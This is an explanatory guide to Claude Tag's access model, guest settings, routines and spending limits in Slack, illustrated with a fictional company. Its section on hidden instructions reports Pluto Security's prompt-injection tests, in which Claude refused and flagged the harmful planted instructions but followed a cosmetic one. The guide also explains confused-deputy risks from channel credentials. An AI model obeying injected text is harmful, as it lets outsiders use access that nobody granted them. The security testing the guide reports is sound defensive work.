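Notes and searches pass on what colleagues have written in Slack, but a channel's connections can also give people material that nobody has posted there. Nadia, a product manager at Ferncastle, belongs to #platform-eng because she plans releases with the engineers. She has no GitHub account and can't open the company's code. She writes, "@Claude does the app still email customers whose free trial has run out?" Claude copies the app repository into the thread's sandbox, finds the code that sends the emails and posts an answer that quotes the relevant lines.

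Anthropic intends this. Ruth gave the channel access to the repository, and Claude doesn't check what Nadia can open herself. Zweben wrote in a June post for Anthropic that a member who can't open a repository can have Claude read it in a channel that has access. Anthropic advises people to ask Claude what it can access from a channel, because they can't work it out from their own permissions.

Nadia can request changes as well as read. If she asks for new wording in the email, Claude can write it and open a draft pull request as the Claude GitHub App. Ferncastle's review rules would still apply, but she wouldn't need a GitHub account to propose the change. She might also get Claude to start one of the repository's automated jobs, unless the checker that reviews Claude's actions in channels stopped it.

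### Why the requester's permissions don't count

Anthropic's two reasons are that several people direct one agent and that it keeps working after they log off. For example, if an engineer replies to Nadia, "check deploy-tools as well", Claude has instructions from two people with different access.

If Claude kept to Nadia's permissions because she started the thread, it would refuse the engineer something he can open himself. If it switched to the engineer's permissions, it would read deploy-tools for him and then post the result where Nadia can see it. If it used only what both of them can open, one person without a GitHub account would stop Claude from reading the engineers' own code for them. A scheduled task that runs at night has no requester whose permissions Claude could use.

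The engineer's case is the strongest part of the argument. Checking the requester's permissions protects the data in a private chat, where only the requester reads the answer, but much less in a shared thread, where others can read it too.

Fixed access has other advantages. According to Anthropic, what Claude can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked", so a team can learn what to expect from it. The limit also applies to powerful users. As Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) points out, people acting through Claude can't bring their own privileges with them. An engineer with permission to delete warehouse tables couldn't delete one through Claude's read-only account. (Tenable was writing in July. Members can now lend Claude their own access for a task, which weakens this advantage.)

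### Channel membership as an access right

The usual objection is known in computer security as the confused deputy problem. Someone who lacks permission to do something gets a program that has permission to do it for them. They never receive the permission, so checking their own account shows nothing wrong.

Pluto Security tested Claude Tag for this problem on private channels and found that Claude didn't let outsiders use its access to Slack messages. It found the risk in the connected tools instead, where any channel member can use Claude's accounts, even without having one of their own. Pluto tells admins to treat a channel's membership list as a list of people who can use every credential attached to the channel.

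By contrast, Slack's own GitHub integration uses each person's GitHub login, according to Tenable, and gives them only what they can already open on GitHub. The Jira and Asana apps work the same way. Nadia couldn't use the GitHub integration to read the private code. With Claude Tag, whoever added her to #platform-eng also gave her a way to read it, perhaps while thinking only about release dates. She wouldn't be on GitHub's list of people with access to the repository, so anyone auditing only that list would miss her.

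Nadia can now read the code by asking Claude, even if the company wants to keep it from her. Her permissions in GitHub haven't changed, and in that sense Tenable is right that inviting someone to a channel gives them no new permissions, since the admin has already fixed what Claude can reach. To account for the access people gain through Claude, Tenable recommends an approval process for invitations to channels with sensitive connections, and reviewing each channel's membership together with the access attached to it.

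Neither security company presents the design as a broken control. Tenable reported its concerns to Anthropic on 30 June, and Anthropic replied about two hours later, explaining the access model. By 2 July it had passed Tenable's comments on the setup process to the product team. Nadia didn't trick Claude either, since she asked openly for something Ruth had made available in the channel.

The problem can get much worse if an admin connects a service such as Google Drive by signing in with their own account. Tenable found that Claude reuses the admin's login. People in the channel could then ask Claude about files that colleagues had shared only with that admin. Connecting the service through a separate account for Claude avoids this.

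### Anthropic's two remedies

Zweben's first suggestion is to set a channel's access to match that of its least-privileged member. In #platform-eng, following this strictly would stop Claude from reading private code for anyone, because Nadia has no access to it. Ruth could instead move release planning to a separate channel with fewer repositories, or decide to let Nadia see the code. She would have to review the channel's access whenever someone joined, because Claude's access doesn't narrow to match a new member's.

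The same post says that the teams who get the most from Claude grant it generous access from the start because it can combine information from many tools. That is hard to reconcile with the least-privileged rule in a channel with mixed membership. Anthropic also recommends starting with a few channels and adding access one grant at a time, which is the safer advice for Ferncastle.

The other suggestion is to restrict who may ask. On the Enterprise plan, admins can use roles to decide who can use Claude at all. Someone without the right role can't start a session, according to Tenable, and Claude treats their messages in existing threads as untrusted. Without that role, Nadia could still read the answers Claude posted for the engineers. She would also lose Claude's help with ordinary questions about the release schedule, since the restriction isn't specific to code.

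How much this matters depends on the data. An engineer could always have pasted the same lines into the channel for Nadia, though probably after considering whether she needed them. The engineers can at least see her request to Claude, which discourages casual snooping. The convenience seems worth it for code that a product manager could see on request, but not for payroll or customers' medical details. Ruth should connect that data only to a private channel whose members all have access to it already.

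### Three routes to the launch plan

Nadia keeps a launch plan in Ferncastle's document store. Suppose Ruth has created a separate document-store account for Claude in #platform-eng and shared only this plan with it. Nadia now has three ways to get Claude to read the plan.

| | The channel's connection | A one-to-one DM on her own account | Her personal connector, used in the channel |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
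| Whose permissions apply | Those of Claude's account | Nadia's | Nadia's, after she allows it |
| Whose name the document store records | Claude's account | Nadia's | Nadia's |
| Who sees the result | Everyone in #platform-eng | Nadia | Everyone in #platform-eng, once Claude posts it |
| Who else can have Claude read the plan this way | Anyone in #platform-eng | Nobody | Nobody |

A DM suits work that Nadia wants to keep to herself, but it gives her less access to code than the channel does. If she repeats her question about trial emails in a DM, Claude can work only with repositories connected to her own account, and she has none. To use DMs, she also needs a linked Claude account with a suitable seat, and an Owner can turn them off for the whole organization.

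The third route, using personal connectors in a channel, is new. In July, Anthropic's *Claude Tag settings map* excluded personal connectors from channels. By early September, Anthropic was offering them in channels to a limited number of organizations. It announced the feature on 24 September, according to *Claude Tag*, an independent writer's reference page on the product. Anthropic has now turned it on for every Team organization. Enterprise organizations were to follow, with a notice in their admin settings when it turned on.

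According to the reference page, Anthropic made the change because most organizations wanted access to follow the person and so kept the list of channel connections short. This is a concession to the critics of channel-based access. In Anthropic's example, an employee asks Claude to compare a plan in her Google Drive with what her team has released. Claude reads the merged code changes through the channel's GitHub access and the plan through her own connector. Before the change, it could not have read the plan.

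If Nadia makes the same request in #platform-eng, Claude first shows her a prompt that nobody else can see. She can refuse, allow the work, or allow it but approve every result before it appears in the thread. She can also save her permission for future tasks in all channels, and Claude will then start them without asking. The detailed work happens in a session only she can open, and she can end it with a private Stop button. If a colleague asks for the same comparison, Claude can offer to use the colleague's own connector but never uses Nadia's.

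Nadia's permissions determine whether Claude can open the plan, but not whether the engineers should read it. If she allows the work without reviewing everything, Claude checks each result for sensitive content, including passwords, pay, medical details and unannounced plans, and holds back anything it flags until she approves it. Anthropic calls this check "a screen, not a guarantee", and it doesn't test whether others in the channel have the same access as Nadia. It could miss an unannounced price in the plan. Both the channel's connection and a colleague's personal connector can give people in the channel data they couldn't open themselves.

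Ruth has limited control over this. On the Enterprise plan, an admin can require people to review every result, but only for the whole organization. In September, an Owner could still set the rule for a single channel. The Team plan doesn't have this option, but an Owner on either plan can add topics for the check to catch, such as board meetings.

No setting turns the feature off everywhere. To keep the document store out of channels completely, Ruth would have to restrict that connector for Ferncastle's Claude accounts and remove any connection she had attached to channels herself. On the Enterprise plan, turning off Claude Opus 5 for the organization also stops personal connectors in channels, because Anthropic uses that model to run the safety checks. But then nobody could use Opus 5 for other work.

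### A routine that outlasts its creator

Nadia finds Claude's answers about the code useful and asks it to post a summary of changes to the app every Monday. Claude sets up a routine that reads the repository each week with the channel's access, although Nadia still can't open the repository. Anthropic doesn't allow routines to use personal connectors, so Claude would need the connection Ruth made, rather than Nadia's connector, to compare the changes with the launch plan.

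Nobody has to approve the routine. In Pluto Security's test, a channel member set up a daily task with one ordinary sentence, and Claude didn't ask for confirmation. Pluto also found no setting that would require approval. In practice, anyone who can ask Claude a question in #platform-eng can also give it recurring work there. Other members can list, change or disable that work, so an engineer could rewrite or stop Nadia's summary.

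This openness is useful to people who don't write software. In *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, Todorova (2026) describes a routine that Molly Villagra, a lawyer at Anthropic with no engineering background, set up. Every Friday, Claude reads the week's comments from the company's lawyers on marketing material and proposes changes to its own review instructions. Villagra approves the changes before they take effect, but she added that precaution herself, in her request.

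The rules for departing employees are awkward. According to Anthropic's *Set up routines*, from July, a routine keeps running if its creator leaves the organization but stops if someone removes the creator from the channel. If Nadia resigned and nobody removed her from #platform-eng, Claude would keep reading the code and posting her Monday summary. If she only moved to another team and left the channel, the summary would stop, even if the engineers had come to depend on it.

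Pluto Security recommends removing departing employees from Claude's channels as part of normal offboarding, and regularly checking that each routine still has an owner on staff. That check has become easier since July, because Owners can now see who created a routine. A forgotten routine that summarizes code changes mostly wastes money, but one that can edit files or start jobs is a bigger problem, since it may keep acting after everyone who understood its purpose has left.

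### Instructions hidden in what Claude reads

Nadia is at least a colleague whom someone chose to add to the channel. But Claude also reads bug reports, web pages and documents that strangers may have written. Some could contain text made to look like instructions for Claude, a technique called prompt injection. If Claude obeyed such text in #platform-eng, someone outside Ferncastle would in effect be using the channel's access. This is much closer to the classic confused deputy, because Claude would be acting for someone whom neither Ruth nor the engineers had allowed to ask.

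In its July tests, Pluto Security hid instructions, all designed to be harmless, in Slack messages and in material from a connected repository. Claude declined the parts that would have been harmful in a real attack and flagged them to the testers. It also refused to create a routine when the request came from text it had been asked to summarize, but it followed a cosmetic formatting rule in a repository's settings.

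Some of this protection comes from the software around the model, which adds a warning to the channel history Claude fetches, telling it to treat the messages as data, not instructions. But Claude still has to follow the warning. Pluto cautions that it tried only a few instructions and that the same model can respond differently to similar text. A differently written instruction might succeed, and Ferncastle has no setting that would guarantee a refusal.

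The tests are also several months old. Pluto described Claude Tag as running on Opus 4.8, and people can now choose newer models, such as Opus 5.5. Those may resist better, but Pluto's results don't show whether they do.

Pluto couldn't have tested hidden instructions against personal connectors in channels either, because they weren't available there in July. Anthropic says Claude is designed to weigh what it reads during those tasks without obeying it, and to take direction only from the person who asked. This is a goal, and an attack that succeeded despite it could misuse Nadia's access to her email or files. Reviewing results would help her catch private information before Claude posted it in the channel, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an unwanted change in the connected tool, because the review covers what Claude posts.

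Pluto advises assuming that a hidden instruction will eventually work and limiting what it could do. Ferncastle's read-only warehouse account already does this for the sign-up data. But Claude can change code, so Ruth might move the deploy-tools repository to a channel where fewer people can post. The discussion could continue in #platform-eng, where Claude would have access to less sensitive code.

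### Two planned checks

In June, Anthropic said it planned two additions to this access model. With the first, a user could approve a single sensitive action without permanently giving Claude wider access. For example, an engineer might allow one correction to the warehouse while Claude's normal account remained read-only. With the second, Claude would act only if both the channel's and the requester's permissions allowed it, so it would refuse Nadia's question about the code but answer an engineer who asked the same thing.

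Tenable described both as optional additions in July, and said organizations would also be able to rely on the user's identity alone in a given channel. Anthropic does not appear to have released either one. Its current documentation describes neither, and a channel that used the second would break the rule that Claude's abilities never depend on who asked.

Personal connectors are the closest thing available. They require approval and use the requester's permissions, but one approval can cover a whole task or, if the person saves it, many later tasks. They also only add to Claude's access, so Nadia can decline to share her calendar and still have Claude read the code through the channel's access.

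Checking the requester's permissions would close that gap, but if an engineer asked about the trial emails, Nadia could still read the answer in the thread unless Anthropic also checked the permissions of everyone in the channel. Nobody makes a request when a routine runs, and Anthropic's June post doesn't specify whether Claude would then check the permissions of the routine's creator, who may no longer work at the company.

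## A trial in one channel, joined by a guest and a partner company

Before giving Claude to the lawyers and engineers, Ferncastle could have tried it in one channel. Suppose Ruth picks #redesign, a public channel where Nadia and a few colleagues are planning a new website. Halfway through the trial, a contractor joins as a guest. Later, Ferncastle shares the channel with a design agency. Both of these changes in Slack affect what Claude does in #redesign, even if Ruth doesn't change her settings.

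### Turning Claude on in one place

Ruth opens the settings page for all of Slack and turns off "Respond in all channels". Then she opens the page for #redesign and turns on the channel's own switch. A channel's switch overrides its workspace's, which overrides the Slack-wide one, so Claude answers in #redesign and stays off elsewhere. But if someone had already turned Claude on for #analytics, it would keep answering there, so Anthropic tells admins to reset any other channel or workspace that has its own setting.

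Ruth can set up the page for a public channel before Claude joins, but a member still has to invite Claude in Slack. If a colleague also invites it to #general, anyone who mentions it there gets a notice that Claude is disabled in the channel.

These switches also stop Claude from answering in group DMs. Claude still answers one-to-one DMs from people with linked Claude accounts unless Ruth turns off direct messages separately. Although the trial limits where Claude answers, it can still search Ferncastle's other public channels from #redesign unless she narrows the search setting.

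Some Team plan organizations can't run a trial this way because, according to Anthropic's settings map, they have a single on-or-off switch for all channels. Companies that link several workspaces through Slack's Enterprise Grid need to choose a channel that belongs to only one workspace, because a channel's own switch doesn't reliably control Claude in channels that span workspaces.

### Keeping Claude out by name

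If the trial goes well, Ruth may want Claude in most channels but never in confidential ones. She can add a blocked pattern, which stops Claude from reading or answering in any channel with a matching name, even if someone invites it. In July, Anthropic listed this kind of blocklist among the controls Claude Tag didn't have.

An asterisk in a pattern stands for any run of characters. The pattern `*-confidential-*` blocks #board-confidential-2027 but doesn't block #board-confidential, which has no hyphen after "confidential".

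Auto-join patterns make Claude join a public channel with a matching name when someone creates or renames it, unless the switch covering that channel is off. If a name matches both an auto-join pattern and a block pattern, the block pattern takes precedence. In July, Anthropic told Slack admins in *What the Claude Slack app can access* that Claude doesn't join channels on its own, but an Owner can now set it up to do so.

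Renaming a channel can undo a block, just as it can trigger a channel rule. If someone renamed #board-confidential-2027 to #board-2027, the channel would no longer match the blocked pattern, and that person could then invite Claude. For an important channel, Ruth should also turn off the channel's own switch, which doesn't depend on the name.

### Removing Claude or switching it off

Unless Tomas has restricted the command in Slack, any member of #redesign can remove Claude by typing "/remove @Claude". Claude can then no longer read the channel's full history or post there. Any member can invite it back, and it then regains the channel's notes and routines.

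The switch is harder to undo, because only an Owner or a Claude Tag admin can change it and Claude stays disabled even if someone invites it again. But Anthropic describes the switch as stopping Claude's responses, while removal also stops it from reading the channel. If Ruth wants the lasting block and also wants Claude to stop reading, she should turn off the switch and remove Claude. Neither step deletes stored data, and Claude may still find a public channel's messages by searching from elsewhere.

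### Replies without a mention

Members may only want Claude to interrupt less. By default, it can answer messages in #redesign that don't mention it. Anthropic's August post on the feature describes four choices Claude has when it reads such a message: give a short answer in the channel, start longer work in a thread, pass the message to work already under way, or say nothing. A short answer is meant to be checkable and to give members new information.

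Nadia can turn this off for everyone by posting "@Claude only respond in this channel when someone @-mentions you" outside any thread. An instruction inside a thread affects only that thread. If Claude doesn't confirm the change, she can use the channel's Configure page, which opens from a link under Claude's replies.

In July, Claude also automatically stopped replying unprompted in a channel where it had nothing useful to answer, according to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*. Mentioning Claude turned unprompted replies back on. The automatic stop isn't a reliable safeguard for sensitive discussions. Pluto Security recommends disabling unprompted replies in sensitive channels, partly because Claude has to read people's messages to decide whether to reply.

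### Limiting who may ask

Anyone who joins #redesign can give Claude work, even without a Claude account. Ruth can restrict who does this with a toggle that only an Owner can change. The toggle applies to every channel and DM in the workspace, so she can't set a rule for #redesign alone.

On the Team plan, the toggle limits use of Claude to people with a linked account in Ferncastle's Claude organization, and there is no finer setting. The toggle works less reliably in channels shared with other companies.

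On the Enterprise plan, people also need a role that grants the "Claude Tag in Slack" capability. Every built-in role grants it, including the ordinary User role. If Ruth turns on the toggle and changes nothing else, it shuts out people without accounts, but anyone with a built-in role can still use Claude.

To exclude Ines, Ruth has to create a custom role without the capability and assign it to Ines through a group. This fails if Ines also belongs to a group whose role includes the capability, because one grant is enough to give her access. Pluto Security warned about both rules in July. An administrator who later added Ines to such a group for an unrelated reason could restore her access without noticing.

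If the exclusion works, Ines gets a private notice when she mentions Claude, and her messages never prompt an automatic reply. Claude can read her replies in a colleague's thread as background but doesn't treat them as requests. In July, Anthropic withheld the text of such replies from Claude. The newer rule lets Claude follow the whole thread, but it also lets someone who isn't allowed to use Claude influence an answer.

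The toggle covers only messages people send themselves. Claude can still answer an automated post that mentions it, such as one from a Slack workflow, so Tomas should check who can edit those workflows before Ruth relies on the restriction.

### Who can change the settings

On the Enterprise plan, Ruth could share this work by making a colleague a Claude Tag admin and Nadia the channel manager for #redesign.

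| Setting | Owner | Claude Tag admin | Channel manager, in assigned channels | Channel member |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude's switch for a channel | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Who in the workspace may ask | Yes | No | No | No |
| Blocked and auto-join patterns | Yes | No | No | No |
| Where a bundle applies | Yes | Yes, except by name pattern | No | No |
| Credentials in the channel's own bundle | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | No |
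| Guest setting | Any value | Restrict or Channel only | No | No |
| Channel instructions and default model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless an admin blocks it |

In Claude Tag, Anthropic now gives people with the built-in Admin role only the powers of an ordinary channel member. In July, they could also edit a bundle's credentials and change who was allowed to use Claude. A company that still relies on its Admins to manage these settings needs to give them the newer Claude Tag permission.

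As channel manager, Nadia could add repositories and connect a new service without asking Ruth, as long as she belonged to #redesign in Slack. She couldn't add certain credentials that use Claude's own identity, such as a Google Cloud service identity, but she could delete them. If she deleted one by mistake, Claude would lose access to the service until an Owner or Claude Tag admin restored the credential.

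Members can change some settings without having any role. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Tag* gave examples in July of settings they could change by telling Claude, including how it formats reports, when it follows a thread and what it does every morning. Ruth can block members from editing the channel's instructions, default model and automatic-reply setting, but the block doesn't apply to Nadia if she is the channel manager.

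### A contractor joins as a guest

Nadia adds Leo, a freelance illustrator, to #redesign. Unless Ruth has changed the guest setting from Restrict, Claude stops answering anyone in the channel, including Ferncastle's own staff. It posts a notice when the first guest arrives in a channel where it has been replying, and another when the last guest leaves.

Under Restrict, Claude looks for guests before it replies. If that check fails, it declines to answer, since Leo might see something he shouldn't. To get Claude working again, the team can move to a channel without guests, or Ruth can choose another setting. In July, her only alternative was Allow, which let guests read Claude's replies and interact with it. Anthropic now offers three settings.

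| | Restrict | Channel only | Full access |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Does Claude answer while a guest is present? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tools, repositories and instructions | Not in use | Only the channel's own | The channel's own and inherited ones |
| Can Claude search or read other channels? | No | No | No |
| Who can choose this option? | Owner or Claude Tag admin | Owner or Claude Tag admin | Owner |

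Channel only is the sensible choice for #redesign. Suppose Ruth has attached the website repository directly to the channel, while the staff handbook is available throughout Slack. While Leo is in the channel, Claude can still work on the website, but it can't use the handbook or any other inherited bundle, connection or instruction. It also can't read or save workspace notes, look up people, or publish web pages on claude.ai.

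Claude also falls back to the standard computing environment in the channel, without any setup script, variables or network setting Ruth chose. This usually removes access, but Leo's arrival could add some if Ruth's network setting was stricter than the standard one.

These limits also apply to conversations that started before Leo joined. The next message from a Ferncastle employee restarts the thread's session with the reduced access. If Leo writes there first, he gets a notice that Claude doesn't respond in channels with guests.

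Leo can read Claude's replies, mention Claude, and answer in its threads. Claude will work with the website repository for him, even if he can't open it on GitHub himself. He can also ask what Claude remembers about the channel and have it change those notes. He can't stop or restart a session or approve a permission request, and clicking an approve button does nothing.

Anthropic tells admins to treat the channel's notes and instructions as visible to guests, so an instruction such as "don't mention the March price rise" could itself reveal the price rise to Leo. The team should remove the instruction and ask Claude to list its notes before he joins.

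If Ruth wants Leo to see answers but not request work, she can turn on the workspace-wide toggle that limits requests to people with a Ferncastle Claude account. Leo doesn't have one, so Claude should decline his requests. But the toggle would also block requests from every employee without an account.

### Sharing the channel with another company

Next, Ferncastle uses Slack Connect to share #redesign with Tidewell, a fictional design agency. Tidewell's staff can open only the channels they've been invited to, and a shared channel can include up to 250 organizations.

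In July, Claude couldn't work in channels shared with another company under any setting. The guest setting now controls those channels too. Its default is still "Restrict", which makes Claude ignore mentions without posting a notice. But Ruth has already chosen "Channel only" so that the team could work with Leo, and this also lets Claude answer Tidewell's staff. She doesn't have to approve anything else when the channel becomes shared.

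An admin who opens Claude to guests across a workspace, thinking of a few contractors, could easily overlook that this also opens it to other companies in every Slack Connect channel that follows the workspace's setting. Setting the option on the channel's own page avoids that, but if someone then shares that channel with another company, people there could use Claude in it too. Slack admins can restrict who may invite outsiders, so Tomas should have Ruth check the channel's access before Ferncastle sends the invitation.

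Anthropic caps Claude's access in Slack Connect channels at the Channel only level, so choosing Full access would add nothing. How Ruth attached each bundle determines whether it remains available under the cap.

| How a bundle reaches #redesign | Does it apply once the channel is shared? |
| :- | :- |
| Attached directly to the channel, before or after sharing | Yes, unless it is only for channels with guests |
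| Inherited from the workspace or all of Slack | No, unless an admin attached it specifically for Slack Connect channels |
| Attached by a rule that matches the channel's name | No, with the same exception |

The website repository is in a bundle attached directly to #redesign, so Claude can use it for anyone it answers there, including Tidewell's designers. The same is true of credentials in the channel's own bundle. If Nadia were the channel manager and connected a customer database to #redesign, Tidewell's staff could ask Claude about the customers, even though Ruth had never approved sharing that data. Ruth should therefore be wary of appointing a channel manager for a channel that includes outsiders.

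Tidewell's staff can read everything Claude posts in the channel. Like Leo, they can ask it to do work and have it read or change the channel's notes. Those notes still belong to Ferncastle, and Claude may rely on them later. If a designer misunderstood the launch date and had Claude add it to the notes, Claude could repeat the wrong date to Nadia's team. Ferncastle's staff can use several commands to control Claude, such as one that mutes it in a thread, but Tidewell's staff can use only the help command.

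Some work stops when the channel becomes shared. Claude won't continue threads it was already working in, so people have to start new ones, and routines set up earlier no longer run. It doesn't answer posts from bots or workflows, or from Tidewell's own Claude if the agency has one, so the two agents shouldn't end up replying to each other in a loop.

Ferncastle's plan affects how easily Ruth can stop Tidewell's staff from asking Claude for work. On Enterprise, the role toggle makes Claude decline their requests while still serving employees whose roles allow it. On Team, the equivalent toggle doesn't always require people to sign in when they write in a Slack Connect channel, so Ruth would have to choose Restrict to block Tidewell reliably. That would also stop Claude from answering her own colleagues in the channel.

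In July, Pluto Security advised companies to keep Claude out of guest and shared channels when it had access to sensitive tools. That advice matters more now that Slack Connect is available. Ferncastle would do better to keep #redesign internal and open a second channel for Tidewell with only the material the agency needs.

### Missing controls

Ruth might have preferred to limit Claude in #redesign to six people, but Anthropic doesn't offer a way to choose who can use Claude in a single channel. She could get close by running the trial in a private channel and adding only those six. Colleagues who wanted to watch then couldn't read it.

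She also can't turn off web search in channels, because the web search setting in Ferncastle's Claude organization covers only chats on claude.ai. A guest or partner can therefore ask Claude to search the web even if she has attached no tools to the channel. To stop group DMs, she has to turn off either all direct messages or Claude's work in every workspace channel that doesn't have its own switch on.

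Several protections that a company may already use don't apply to Claude in Slack. An Enterprise organization can limit its claude.ai accounts to approved network addresses, such as its office's. That allowlist doesn't check requests made in Slack, because they reach Anthropic from Slack's servers and not from the sender's network. Ines could be blocked from claude.ai at home and still ask Claude for sales figures in #analytics. Ferncastle's Slack policy on how long people stay signed in doesn't limit Claude's sessions either.

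Claude can't tell which country a message comes from, for the same reason. If Ferncastle has staff in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, Anthropic tells it to require linked accounts, because Anthropic restricts sign-in from those regions. But the restriction applies only at sign-in, so someone who links an account in London and then travels can keep sending Claude requests from anywhere Slack works.

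## A monthly spending limit that is reached

Ruth can cap what a single channel spends, but she can't choose which people use Claude there. For one invented month, she sets a limit of $1,000 for all of Ferncastle and $400 for #platform-eng. The engineers reach their channel's limit on the 20th, while Claude is still working on a bug.

### Who pays

Work in channels and group DMs draws on the balance Ruth funds, which Anthropic's *Work with Claude Tag* calls the usage balance. One-to-one DMs normally count against the sender's seat, their paid place on the company's Claude plan. The table follows the billing rules in Anthropic's *Set a spend limit*, from October 2026.

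| Work | Who pays | What limits it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A task in a channel | Ferncastle | The organization's limit and the channel's limit |
| A task in a group DM | Ferncastle | The organization's limit and the default channel limit |
| A one-to-one DM from someone with a linked Claude account | The sender's seat | The seat's usual limits |
| A one-to-one DM from someone without one | Ferncastle, for a limited time | Separate limits for each member |
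| Reading a channel, deciding whether to reply, and short replies from what Claude already knows | Nobody | Nothing |

In July, Anthropic billed all DMs to the member's own seat. Now an employee who hasn't linked a Claude account can try Claude in a DM at Ferncastle's expense. The trial ends seven days after the first DM that Claude answers in the trial, or sooner if the employee's usage reaches $50 or the default channel limit, whichever is lower. Each person gets one trial, and the seven days keep running even if Ruth turns DMs off. Afterward, Claude asks the employee to link an account.

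These trials could cost more than Ruth expects, because Anthropic counts them toward the organization's limit. Twenty employees who each used $50 would use up Ferncastle's whole $1,000. Claude may also greet new users with an offer of a morning brief and an end-of-day summary, and an employee who clicks Start sets up both at the company's cost. None of this usage appears in the spending breakdown by channel. Ruth can prevent this usage by turning off DMs or by requiring everyone who uses Claude to have an account. Setting the default channel limit to zero also works, but that default applies to every channel without its own limit.

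### Limits for the organization and its channels

The organization's limit caps Claude Tag's total monthly spending across every Slack workspace that Ferncastle has connected. The default limit applies separately to each group DM and to each channel that has no limit of its own. Ruth can set an individual limit for any channel from its row in the spending table. In July, Anthropic allowed this only for channels that already had their own scope.

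Suppose Ruth sets the default at $100. #general, #analytics and #legal can then each spend up to $100, and #platform-eng can spend up to its individual limit of $400. Ruth can't reserve money for a channel, so if enough other channels and group DMs were busy, they could use up the $1,000 before the engineers had spent their $400. The individual limit does guarantee that the engineers leave at least $600 for everyone else.

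The importance of the organization's limit depends on the plan. On the Team plan, Claude won't work in channels until an Owner has bought credits, and raising the limit adds no money to the balance. On an invoiced Enterprise plan, setting a limit is only "recommended", but the bill has no upper bound without one. Companies that pay through a reseller can't open the page for setting limits.

### From the first warning to the limit

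Claude posts a warning in Slack when spending passes 75% of a limit and another when it passes 90%.

| | #platform-eng | All of Ferncastle |
| :- | :- | :- |
| First warning (75%) | $300 | $750 |
| Second warning (90%) | $360 | $900 |
| Limit | $400 | $1,000 |

On the 10th, a task pushes spending in #platform-eng past $300. Claude posts a notice in the channel, outside any thread, so everyone there can see it. In the notice, Claude gives the share of the limit used and explains that an Owner can raise the limit. A week later, Claude posts another notice when spending reaches $360.

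On the 19th, Ines asks for a chart in #analytics, and the request takes Ferncastle's total past $750. The company-wide warning appears in #analytics because Anthropic has Claude post it wherever it was working when spending crossed the threshold. The engineers, who have spent about half the money, may not see it. If a lawyer's request had crossed the threshold, the warning would have appeared in #legal, and Ruth would have missed it unless she belonged to that channel.

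In June, Anthropic said it alerted admins at 75% and 95% of any limit. Its current instructions for setting a limit describe only the notices in Slack, so Ruth should check the usage page herself instead of waiting for an alert.

The next day, #platform-eng reaches its $400 monthly limit while Claude is fixing the bug. Claude stops and tells the engineer in the thread, "You've reached a Claude Tag spend limit." The message is the same for a channel's limit and the organization's, so the engineer can't tell from it whether Claude still works elsewhere. He can request more usage without leaving Slack. The notification an admin receives names either the limit or the usage balance as the cause.

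Ruth raises the channel's limit to $500. Claude doesn't resume by itself, so the engineer has to mention it again in the same thread. Another warning can appear at $450, 90% of the new limit. The organization's limit is still $1,000, and Ferncastle has spent $760. If the engineers use their extra $100, the rest of the company will have $140 left for the month.

If the total reaches $1,000, employees with linked accounts can still use Claude in one-to-one DMs, because Ruth's limits don't cover those. That helps Ines finish a document of her own, but it is less useful to an engineer who relies on the channel's warehouse connection, which isn't available there.

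The limits reset at the start of the next month.

### List price and the invoice

Anthropic counts usage toward a limit at list price, even if the customer has negotiated a discount. If Ferncastle has a 20% discount and a $1,000 limit, Claude stops when the company owes $800. Ruth would have to set the limit at $1,250 to allow a bill of $1,000.

The usage page, where Ruth sets limits, shows list prices, while the analytics page shows billed amounts after the discount. The same spending in #platform-eng could appear as $400 on the usage page and $320 on the analytics page. She should use the list price to judge how close a channel is to its limit.

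### How firm the limit is

In June, Anthropic called the organization's limit "a hard cap" that spending can't exceed. Its current documentation is less definite and gives two different accounts of what happens at the limit. Anthropic tells admins that Claude declines work that would exceed a limit and doesn't silently cut it short. That suggests a check before the work begins, although nobody can know in advance what an open-ended bug fix will cost. But in its instructions for setting the limit, Anthropic says Claude stops when usage reaches the limit and reports that it couldn't finish.

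Spending in trial DMs can exceed the limit, according to the documentation, because Claude checks limits only when a message arrives and work already under way can continue past them. For example, an employee with a $50 limit who had used $49 could start a long task and end well above $50.

Anthropic doesn't describe the same gap for channels, and it doesn't say how far spending might exceed any limit. Ruth can expect the limit to stop new requests soon after spending reaches it, but she has no good reason to treat it as exact. If Ferncastle must not spend more than $1,000, she should set the limit somewhat lower. A discount also leaves some margin, because the invoice is smaller than the amount Anthropic counts.

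### Rate limits and other stops

Claude can also stop because requests are arriving too fast. This is a rate limit, and raising a spending limit doesn't affect it. The wording of Claude's message shows what to do.

| What Claude reports | Cause | What helps |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A Claude Tag spend limit | The channel or the organization has reached its limit | An Owner raises the limit, or a new month begins |
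| The organization's extra usage limit | Ferncastle has reached a separate cap in its Claude usage settings | An Owner raises that cap, or the next usage period begins |
| Usage credits aren't available | The balance can't cover the request | An admin enables or buys credits |
| A rate limit on starting sessions or delivering messages | Too many requests in a few seconds | The sender waits briefly and sends the message again |
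| API rate limits | Claude's own requests to the model came too quickly | Claude usually retries by itself, up to three times |

A message that Claude rejects because of a rate limit on new sessions or deliveries costs nothing. An API rate limit can interrupt a task, but Anthropic says the work isn't lost. One task can send many requests to the model in a short time, so a company might see an API rate limit error the first time anyone uses Claude, even if its limits are configured correctly. If the error appears constantly, Ferncastle can spread out its heaviest tasks or ask its Anthropic account team about the limits.

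### Work that nobody asked for

After the engineers reach their limit, Ruth wants to know what used the money. The analytics page divides channel spending into four categories. "Engaged" covers threads, such as the bug fix, where someone mentioned Claude, replied to it or asked it for a reminder. "Scheduled" covers recurring work, such as Nadia's Monday summary of code changes. "Proactive" covers work Claude starts before anyone addresses it. "Monitoring" covers reading the channels Claude belongs to, and Anthropic doesn't bill for it.

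A channel can run up costs even when nobody mentions Claude. Suppose one engineer says the app is slow and another posts an error message. Ferncastle pays nothing for Claude to read both messages. If Claude then opens a thread and investigates, Anthropic bills the investigation as Proactive work. Engineers who don't want their $400 spent this way can turn off "Respond automatically" for the channel.

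When Claude began using more of a channel's context in August, Anthropic said the extra context didn't count toward usage or spending limits on any plan. But it said the update came "at no additional cost today", so it may charge for the extra context later.

The analytics page also projects the month-end total and lets Ruth download spending by channel. It updates once a day, so the work that took #platform-eng to its limit won't appear until the next day. The shares for each category are approximate, and Anthropic tells customers to use the invoice for exact amounts.

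### Estimating a budget

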